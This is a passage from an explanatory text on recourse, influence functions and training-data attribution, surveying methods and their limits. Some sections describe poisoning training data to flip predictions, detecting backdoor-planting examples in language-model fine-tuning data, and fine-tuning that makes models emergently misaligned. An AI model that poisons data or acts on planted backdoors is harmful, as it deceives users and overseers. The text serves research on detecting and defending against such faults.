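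One argument for telling applicants about every option is that someone who needs the loan may not care whether having a telephone makes them a better borrower. Another is that a lender that removes such options hides the fact that its model can be gamed. König and colleagues answer that people who want to challenge a decision should get a separate explanation that includes the options open to gaming. That division seems fair, provided that applicants know they can ask for the separate explanation.

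A lender could instead build a model that is harder to game. To measure how this affects accuracy, Cheon and colleagues trained 901 models to detect automated accounts on Twitter and worked out which predictions an account could change through realistic edits. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (random guessing scores 0.5).

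| How they chose the model | Predictions open to gaming | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy, ignoring gaming | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Only features that accounts can't change | 0% | 0.570 |
| Check with simplified constraints | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Check with full constraints | 9.9% | 0.727 |

Removing every changeable feature left a model little better than guessing, while the full check prevented most gaming for a modest loss of accuracy. The simplified check was dangerous because it reported that none of the chosen model's predictions could be gamed. These results describe edits that accounts could make, and nobody observed how many real accounts would try them. In lending, a general penalty on changeable features would also harm honest applicants, because it would remove the same options that let them improve.

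### Unequal costs

Two applicants with the same score from the bank's formula can need different raises to reverse a denial. Suppose another applicant also has income 5 and savings 1, but supports relatives and saves only 10% of any raise. This person needs a raise of 2/1.1 units, or $18,182, while the first applicant needs $13,333. A counterfactual that ignores causes would suggest the same change to both. If people in one ethnic group more often support relatives, the group will find it harder to reverse a denial.

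Leaving a protected attribute out of the model doesn't prevent gaps in recourse between groups. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on the German credit data without gender, then compared men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. The difficulty of recourse still differed between them.

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) distinguish several things a fair system might equalise. Equal effectiveness means the suggested changes work for similar shares of each group. Equal choice means each group has a similar number of working options. They also consider individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar suggestions. Their software rewards explanations that meet these goals, and they tested it on three benchmark datasets.

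A lender should be careful about fixing unfairness in the explanations alone. If the model makes approval harder for women, the program that generates the advice could make it equally demanding for both sexes by withholding the easier options from men. The explanations would look fairer, but the model would be unchanged and nobody would be better off. Comparing the easiest change that would get each person approved would still reveal the gap.

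### Similar applicants, opposite advice

Individual fairness also has a mathematical limit. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider explanations that give each feature a single number, including the change suggested by a counterfactual. In their terms, a method is recourse sensitive if its explanation points towards a good enough result whenever the person can reach one. It is robust if it is continuous, so that the explanation never jumps between nearly identical people. They prove that for almost any definition of a good enough result, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

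One feature and the model f(x) = x² are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Moving right works for anyone at −0.25 or above, since (−0.25 + 1)² − (−0.25)² = 0.5. By symmetry, moving left works for anyone at 0.25 or below. A person at −0.3 can therefore succeed only by moving left, and a person at 0.3 only by moving right, so the explanation must be negative at −0.3 and positive at 0.3. If it is continuous, it must be 0 somewhere in between. A person at that point could succeed by moving in at least one direction, but an explanation of 0 gives no direction.

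Every method therefore fails on some models. Integrated gradients gives continuous scores in Fokkema and colleagues' examples, so it sometimes points people in the wrong direction. The nearest counterfactual always points towards a good enough result if one is within reach, so the direction it suggests sometimes changes abruptly between similar people. If the model's output is x², for example, a person just below 0 would be told to decrease x, while a person just above 0 would be told to increase it. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when it conflicts with continuity, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation.

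The conflict doesn't arise for every model. A set of approved inputs is convex if the straight line between any two of them never leaves the set. When the set is convex, each applicant has only one closest approved input by straight-line distance, and it changes smoothly as the applicant's inputs change. The bank's linear formula gives a convex set, but adding a squared term can make it non-convex.

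For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of explanations. In the example, someone at −0.3 would receive only "left", someone at 0 would receive both "left" and "right", and someone at 0.3 would receive only "right". Each set contains the options that are within reach and would work for that person, so near neighbours always have at least one option in common. Fokkema and colleagues present this as a preliminary idea and do not develop a method for computing the sets. For a bank, flipsets are a practical approximation, although a list of the few easiest options could still leave out the one that two similar applicants share.

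## Training-data influence: which examples shaped a prediction

Recourse advice covers changes the applicant can make, but the denial may result from a flaw in the bank's model. In that case, the bank may need to know which past loans in its training data led to the denial, so that it can correct or drop those records.

### The leave-one-out effect

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. This change is called the example's leave-one-out effect, and it can be measured in the model's parameters, in one prediction or in the loss on a test case.

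Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. Its training labels are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss is ½(y − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the labels, so θ = 1. Removing the 4 lowers the prediction to 0, a leave-one-out effect of −1. Removing one of the 0s instead raises the prediction to 4/3, an effect of +1/3.

Measuring each training example's effect takes a new training run, so a bank with 100,000 past loans would have to train its model another 100,000 times. An influence function estimates all the effects from one trained model.

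### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang adapted the formula from statistics. Its derivation changes an example's weight slightly instead of removing the example. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples. Giving example z a small extra weight ε means that training now minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each example already has a weight of 1/n in R(θ), so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

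At a minimum the gradient is zero. The original parameters θ̂ therefore satisfy ∇R(θ̂) = 0, and the new ones, θ̂ + Δ, satisfy

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift Δ, the first term is approximately HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The second term is approximately ε∇L(z, θ̂), if we ignore products of two small quantities. Solving for the shift gives

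Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

With ε = −1/n, this becomes an estimate of how the parameters shift when training omits z. Multiplying by the gradient of an output f, such as a prediction or a test loss, gives the effect on that output:

change in f on removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

In the example, the gradient of the loss on the 4 is θ − y = −3, the curvature is 1 and n is 4. The estimated change is ¼ × (−3) = −0.75, but the true change is −1. The gap comes from one of the ignored products. Removing the 4 also removes its share of the curvature, which leaves 0.75 instead of 1. Dividing the estimate by this remaining curvature gives the true change, −0.75 / 0.75 = −1. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 1,000 labels the estimate for a mean is 0.1% too small.

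The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of neural networks.

Published influence scores use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang's score describes adding weight to an example, so a positive influence on a test loss means the example is harmful. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign. The scores below describe removal, so a positive score means the test loss would rise without the example, which therefore helped. For a test case with the label 4, the training example labelled 4 scores (−3) × (−0.75) = 2.25, so it helped. For a test case with the label 0, it scores 1 × (−0.75) = −0.75, so it did harm. Removing the example actually changes the losses by 3.5 and −0.5. The estimates have the right signs, but their sizes are rough because removing one example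 out of four is a large change.

The Hessian matters more when a model has many parameters. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and asked which training images helped it recognise a particular 7. Without the Hessian, the formula gives every training 7 a helpful influence and every 1 a harmful one, but including the Hessian shows that many of the 7s are harmful. The inverse Hessian accounts for the greater influence of examples that push the parameters in directions the other examples hardly constrain. Examples that the model fits badly also have more influence, because their gradients are larger.

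### Making the estimate affordable

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and large language models have billions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building this matrix by using fast Hessian-vector products to solve for H⁻¹∇f once per test case. They then multiply the result by each training example's gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that a common solver of this kind often needs thousands of iterations. For language models, most researchers use a simpler approximation of the Hessian instead.

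| Method | How it treats curvature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The same in every direction | One gradient per training example |
| TrackStar | An estimate from how compressed gradients vary together | One more pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer, with no interaction between layers | One more pass over the training data |
| EK-FAC | As K-FAC, with a better estimate of the curvature's size in each direction | Two more passes |
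| SOURCE | Constant within each of a few segments of training | Saved checkpoints, and a curvature estimate for each segment |
| MAGIC | Exact at every training step | Three to five times the cost of training, for each query |

A query is the output or behaviour that someone wants to explain. Gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so a training example scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. TrackStar also rescales every gradient to the same length, which stops a few very large ones from dominating. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recommends TrackStar for the largest training sets because it stores compressed gradients and can reuse them for new queries.

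For one input, the gradient with respect to a layer's weights is the outer product of the vector entering the layer and the gradient at its output. K-FAC assumes that these two vectors vary independently, so it can record how each varies in its own matrix and invert the matrices separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have 33.6 million in total.

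*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model using four GPUs. This speed test used 512 short training sequences, and a real training set would take far longer. Predicting the scores is sometimes faster than computing them. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trained a small text model to imitate gradient-similarity scores. The small model produced scores 35 times faster than computing them on the 4-billion-parameter target model, but it did much worse on kinds of text absent from its own training data.

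### Tracing the training run

SOURCE and MAGIC follow how the parameters changed during training. A formula that uses only the final model has no information about the order of the training examples, which can matter even for a model as simple as the mean. Suppose θ starts at 0 and training uses each of the four labels once, moving θ a quarter of the way towards each label. If the 4 comes last, θ ends at 1, and omitting the 4 lowers it by 1. If the 4 comes first, θ rises to 1 and the three 0s then bring it down to 0.42, so omitting the 4 lowers it by only 0.42.

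*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes influence by working backwards through a recorded training run. At each step, it calculates how a slightly different weight on each example would have changed the update, and how that change would have affected the final output. Adding up these effects gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight. This derivative is specific to one model, with its particular initialization and data order. It describes the effect of a small change in weight, so its predictions get worse as more data is removed.

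For a single test image and a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, and EK-FAC was at least 20 times slower. But each further query takes MAGIC about as long as the first, while it adds little to EK-FAC's total time. MAGIC also needs smooth training, which means that slightly changing an example's weight never abruptly changes the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple remedy is to start the analysis after a few hundred steps, which leaves out the influence of the earlier data.

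Long training runs are also difficult for MAGIC because the gradient it carries backwards can grow with each step. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), it grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, or by a factor of roughly 50 to 150 over 1,000 steps. The scores can also depend on the order of the data. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy affects a language model's values, therefore repeated its MAGIC analysis with different orders. In all ten runs, the predicted ranking of five removed groups of documents matched the ranking after retraining.

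SOURCE, introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), is a compromise. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE divides the training run into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature within each are stationary and independent. It can still be slow. In a test planned for *MathaMAGICal*, the software passed a 24-hour limit while still preparing the first segment.

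Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to MAGIC that the available compute allows, because in their tests the methods that need less compute agreed much less well with retraining. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from the training run, but companies that publish a model's weights often release only the final version. Outsiders can then use these two methods only for fine-tuning, meaning further training they do themselves.

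### Data Shapley values

The leave-one-out effect compares the full dataset with the same dataset minus one example. Data Shapley values average an example's contribution over all the orders in which the examples could be added, as SHAP does for features.

Suppose the model of the mean predicts 0 before it has any data. Adding the 4 raises the prediction by 4 if the 4 comes first, by 2 after one of the 0s, by 4/3 after two and by 1 after all three. The four positions are equally likely, so the data Shapley value of the 4 is the average of these increases, 2.08. Each 0 gets −0.36. The four values add up to 1, the final prediction.

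The leave-one-out contributions are +1 for the 4 and −1/3 for each 0, which add up to 0, so Data Shapley values make more sense for dividing a payment among data suppliers. A developer can't use them to predict the effect of deleting one record, because removing the 4 lowers the prediction by 1, not 2.08. Data Shapley also gives credit to duplicate records, though each may have no leave-one-out effect because the other remains.

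As with SHAP, the exact calculation covers every subset, but here each subset needs its own training run, so practical versions rely on approximation.

### Techniques shared with feature attribution

Following Zhang and colleagues, the table pairs methods for scoring features with methods for scoring training examples that use the same technique.

| Technique | For input features | For training examples |
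|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Cover part of an image | Leave-one-out retraining |
| Average over all subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Take one gradient | Plain gradient | Gradient similarity |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn, which adds up gradient similarity over the training run |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels |

To build a datamodel, a researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which training examples were present. Each example's coefficient is its influence score, just as a word's coefficient is its score in LIME.

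In practice, influence differs from feature attribution mainly in how long a result takes to check. Removing a feature and rerunning the model takes a moment, but properly removing a training example means retraining the model. This is why researchers put so much effort into approximating influence, and why it is worth checking whether anyone has confirmed an influence result by retraining.

### Finding mislabelled and poisoned examples

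To look for wrong labels, an engineer can rank training examples by self-influence, the estimated rise in an example's own loss if it were left out of training. In the model of the mean, the 4 has a self-influence of 2.25 and each 0 has 0.25, so a reviewer would check the 4 first. The 4 may be a typing error or a correct but unusual value, and its self-influence would be the same either way.

Koh and Liang tested the idea on 4,147 training emails for a spam filter, flipping 10% of the labels at random. They simulated a reviewer who checked emails starting with the highest self-influence and corrected any wrong labels. For the same number of emails checked, this corrected more labels than checking at random or starting with the highest losses, and models trained on the repaired data were more accurate. Real labelling mistakes may be harder to find than random ones. If annotators consistently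 mislabel one kind of email, the model may fit those labels well, and their self-influence would be low.

Influence can also locate a gap in the training data. Koh and Liang used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict who would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made mistakes about other children. For one of these mistakes, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Reading the model's weights would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked children. Koh and Liang had planted the fault, so they knew the cause of the mistakes without retraining the model.

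An attacker can use the same mathematics to decide which training examples to alter. Koh and Liang took 591 test images of dogs and fish that a network classified correctly, and for each one tried to flip the prediction by making an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images. After they retrained the network's top layer, 57% of the predictions flipped. When they altered ten training images for each test image, all but one flipped.

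Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025) looked for poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of these examples installed a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Their method, RepT, compares examples by their internal activations and the gradients of those activations, instead of by gradients over the weights. On Llama 3, at least 99% of RepT's 100 top-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with 3% for a standard influence function.

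The Llama 3 model misbehaved on 99.5% of triggered prompts after training on the poisoned data, and never after training on clean data. This confirms that the poisoned examples as a group caused the behaviour. RepT's figures measure how well it finds the poisoned examples, but not how many of them someone would have to remove to eliminate the backdoor.

Speed matters when the dataset is large. Kachler and colleagues hid 66 toxic examples among 10,000 chat records and compared how well their small text model and LESS, a gradient method, could find them. The small model scored 0.65 and LESS 0.66, where 1 means that every toxic example is ranked ahead of all the other records. The small model took about six minutes, including its own training, and LESS took 80 minutes. The researchers did not retrain the chat model without the toxic records, but relied on earlier work in which such retraining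 had reduced toxic behaviour.

### Selecting training data

Developers can also use influence scores to choose training examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters on general instructions, although the target task was summarising conversations. At every step, and separately for each layer, their software compared each example's gradient with the gradient on held-out summaries and ignored the lower-scoring half of the batch. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. On the target task it was 5.11, compared with 6.31 for a model trained on all the examples.

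Because the selection happened during training, the result doesn't depend on an untested prediction. But the experiment had no control that ignored a random half of each batch. Training on all the data made the model worse at summaries over time, so some of the improvement might have come from using less data. The wider evidence on data selection is mixed, and Kachler and colleagues cite a study in which a simpler activation-based method outperformed influence at larger scales.

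Developers may instead want to remove a dangerous ability. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on text that included hazardous biology, then used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. They retrained the model without the 10% of tokens that contributed most. Its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random. This confirmed that the ranking had found tokens that affected the test loss, though a higher loss doesn't by itself show that the model had lost the ability.

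### Tracing the behaviour of a fine-tuned language model

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which examples were responsible. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned.

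An influence function needs a gradient, but "gives harmful answers" has no formula to differentiate. Paulo and colleagues had the model answer each of 44 questions ten times and had a second language model score the answers. They then combined the gradients of the answers' probabilities, weighted by the scores, so that the result pointed towards harmful answers and away from harmless ones. They used this combined gradient in place of ∇f.

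They checked the ranking by removing a fifth of the data and retraining, with 12 random seeds for each condition.

| Data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing the advice that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so influence scores captured something that the classifier missed. But removing the most influential data still left two in five of the model's answers misaligned, and even the least influential advice produced a misaligned model when Paulo and colleagues trained on enough of it. The scores also worked best for the model they were computed on, so a developer can't fully rely on a ranking from a different model.

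*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses as its query a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than a particular answer. In all four datasets, half of whose examples were harmless, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the trait, and this worked better than using a standard influence function. A simpler score, which measures how far an example's activations lie along that direction, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161. It does not estimate a leave-one-out effect, but in many settings it filtered the data about as well.

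Retraining doesn't always support an influence ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four language models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples ranked as most helpful to this behaviour and the 2.5% ranked as most harmful. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, which were no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

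The results may differ from those of Paulo and colleagues partly because they removed eight times as large a share of the data. Their dataset also consisted entirely of bad advice, whereas only a few examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set have much to do with declining to answer.

Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions and rewrote the answers. Rewriting them to decline the question made the retrained models decline more often, and rewriting them to attempt a response made the models decline less often. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. The ranking had therefore found examples worth editing, even though it had not reliably predicted the effect of deleting them.

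## What an influence ranking misses or mistakes

Luo and colleagues' rankings did not reliably predict what happened when they deleted data. This may be partly because the influence formula, which multiplies gradients by the inverse of the curvature at the end of training, has a derivation that holds only under conditions that neural networks usually don't meet.

### Where the derivation breaks

The derivation treats the trained parameters as the only minimum of the average loss. The model of the mean has one minimum, at θ = 1 for the labels 0, 0, 0 and 4. If the model instead predicts a + b, where a and b are both parameters, every pair that adds up to 1 is a minimum, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. A network with more parameters than training examples also has many minima. Two training runs can end far apart, so part of the difference between a model and its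 retrained copy may not be caused by the missing example.

The formula also needs positive curvature in every direction. In the a + b model, raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is 0 and the Hessian has no inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual fix, which is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping shrinks the estimates. With λ = 0.5, the estimated effect of removing the 4 from the model of the mean changes from −0.75 to −0.75/1.5 = −0.5, while the true effect is still −1.

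Training should also have converged, but developers often stop early to save computation or avoid overfitting. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), modern networks typically stop at parameters that are neither optimal nor stationary, so the gradient there is not zero. Suppose a developer stops training the model of the mean at θ = 0.8, then removes one of the 0s and resumes training until θ converges. θ rises by 0.53, to 1.33, but 0.2 of that rise would have happened without the removal, because further training on all four labels would have raised θ to 1.

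Finally, the formula estimates the effect of a small change in the data. Removing one example from a million is usually a small enough change, but removing a tenth of the dataset is too large.

### From "fragile" to a different quantity

Koh and Liang's estimates matched retraining for a small network with 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested whether this held for other networks. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature) and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for the 2,600-parameter network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

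Some of the disagreement came from the measurements. To measure the effect of removing an example, Basu and colleagues briefly continued training the finished model without it instead of retraining from scratch. When they continued training on ImageNet with every photograph included, the loss on one test image still changed by 0.679. The extra training could therefore hide the effect of removing a photograph.

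*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the disagreement between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence formula describes changes near the trained ones. Second, damping holds the parameters close to their current values. Third, training stopped before it converged. Fourth, the formula is a linear approximation, and fifth, software solves it inexactly. For most networks, the last two contributed at most a tenth as much as the other causes.

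The estimates therefore match a different quantity well. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function, and define it as the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ are the trained parameters and D measures how far a prediction differs from the trained model's. The first term penalizes changes to predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on the example z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. The result is the trained model, adjusted to forget z while otherwise changing as little as possible.

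| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | With continued training | With the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 removals, so the individual figures are rough, but the last column is consistently much higher. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are accurate, but for a different quantity from the one people usually assume. The adjusted model is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but a bank can't use it to determine whether a model trained without a certain record would have approved the loan.

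### Noise between training runs

The leave-one-out effect is also hard to measure directly, because training twice on the same data gives two different models. Each run starts from different random parameters and takes the data in a different random order.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise in two small image datasets. For every pair of training and test images, they tested whether removing the training image had an effect distinguishable from zero. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the removal did nothing. When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for handwritten digits and 0.69 for colour photographs. When only the order of the data varied, it was 0.03 for the digits and 0.49 for the photographs.

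A few pairs did show a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting influence estimates only in such cases. Their training sets had 150 and 500 images. In a larger dataset, a single example usually matters less, so the noise is likely to be a bigger problem.

Averaging over many training runs gives a more stable target, which *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* calls the expected leave-one-out effect. Measuring this effect takes a lot of compute. To measure it for 50 training examples, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 runs on a dataset of only 1,024 text sequences.

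Averaging over training runs can hide some of an example's effects. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a small regression task in which removing one point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The paper proposes comparing the whole distributions of models retrained with and without the example. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate the derivative through a long training run even when the loss has many minima. This supports using influence functions for neural networks, although it doesn't remove the noise from any particular run.

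### Groups that matter more than their members

Suppose the training labels are 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the model predicts their mean, 2. The gradient for each 4 is 2 − 4 = −2, and the influence function estimates that removing one 4 lowers the prediction by 0.5. The estimates for the two 4s add up to 1, but removing both lowers the prediction by 2, to 0.

Exact leave-one-out effects don't solve this. Removing one 4 lowers the mean by 0.67, so the two separate effects add up to 1.33, which is less than the effect of removing both. Once the first 4 is removed, removing the second has a larger effect because it is one of three labels instead of four and is further from the mean.

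An influence ranking can entirely miss a group of records that together determine a prediction. For example, a bank's model might predict the average outcome of past loans in each town, and the bank might refuse applicants from one town only because the town's two records are both defaults. Removing either record leaves the town's average unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. The influence function also gives 0, because the model fits both records perfectly and their gradients are 0.

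Real groups have often been easier to rank than this example suggests. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues removed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples, from each of five datasets and retrained a logistic regression each time. The summed estimates usually understated the effect but ranked the groups well, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where this pattern fails, and their results for logistic regression may not carry over to neural networks.

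*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that choosing the examples with the largest individual effects can miss the most influential pair, even in linear regression. Members of a group may amplify one another's effects, as the two 4s do, or partly cancel them. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) therefore adds terms for interactions between pairs of examples. Its method builds a group one example at a time, scoring each candidate given those already chosen. For the two 4s, including the next term of the mathematical expansion changes the estimate from −1 to −1.5, still short of the actual −2.

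### What the top ten examples contain

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the data from which a language model learned a grammatical pattern or a fact. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, then removed the sentences that contained each one from the training text. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, with training sets from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the missing sentences probably explained those errors.

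For each case, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect version. They counted how many of the top ten came from the removed data. The table gives the best result among the three influence methods for the largest models.

| Target | Example | Share of top ten with the target | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
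| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts | Paris is the capital of France | 35% | Lower |

The keyword search was BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query. It was perfect for reflexives, probably because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the reflexive, so any sentence containing "himself" scores highly. An engineer who wants examples of a particular word should therefore try a keyword search first.

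Most of the remaining examples were related to the target. For reflexives, a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" contains a pronoun that matches its subject. For words that need a negative, some sentences had the word or the negative, but not both.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues looked more closely at the model trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% of the top ten training examples mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. A few stated the same relation for a different country, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had rescaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

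These examples could be mistakes, but a model may learn from them. A model trained on many mentions of Paris becomes more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a city. Removing the sentences about the facts lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, so the models had evidently learned many of the facts from other text. This left only 52 facts to test for one model and 261 for the other. The experiment used one architecture and one random seed for each training set.

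Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether such indirect evidence matters. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models with 67 million parameters. Sentences containing the pattern made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. The researchers then ranked only the sentences without the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of these, and retrained. For every pattern and every model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points.

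For the five patterns common enough to compare, removing direct evidence (60,000 sentences that contained the pattern) did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. An auditor who dismissed every example without the pattern would have discarded the more important data.

### Errors along the training run

Methods that follow the training run, such as TracIn, don't need a single minimum or full convergence, but they make other errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods usually assume plain gradient descent. Most developers train with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients. Removing an example also changes that record, which the usual formula ignores.

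They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining that left an example out of one training step. With the AdamW version, the rank correlation with retraining rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate (the size of each training step), but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

The remaining error comes mainly from the linear approximation at each step. It grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example is used, because each step adds to it. Estimates are therefore least reliable for data used early in a long run.

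### When methods disagree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 influence methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal activations, a separate model's measure of text similarity, or shared words. Rankings from methods that used different kinds of information had little in common on every model and dataset tested. A developer who can't retrain the model to check a ranking may therefore learn little by comparing it with one from a different kind of method.

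They also ran a simpler test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. A method that needs less compute may therefore be a reasonable substitute for one of the same kind that needs more.

Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain models to test the methods, so the low agreement doesn't show which one is right. They warn that because the methods disagree, someone could choose whichever one supports their claim, much as a lender could choose a convenient counterfactual. A company accused of training on someone's books could do this, so an auditor should choose the method before seeing any rankings.

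### Using a concept as the query

Some bad rankings come from a poor choice of query. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful opinions and examined its answer to a question about revenge. The answer was violent but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. A standard influence function, which uses the loss on the whole answer, mostly returned training data about topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

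Their method, Concept Influence, replaces that loss with a direction v in the activations of one layer:

influence of z on the concept = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here a(x) is the layer's activations on the test input, and v · a(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. With a direction for "evil", the top-ranked data were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Retraining supported the new rankings, both in the filtering experiments described earlier and when Kowal and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% or 20% of the data. Training on this selection could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. For a dataset of insecure code, the model trained on all the data had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected data scored about ten times higher.

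The advantage was smaller on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning on all of it raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When Kowal and colleagues kept only a small share of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than the standard function, though within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than 10%.

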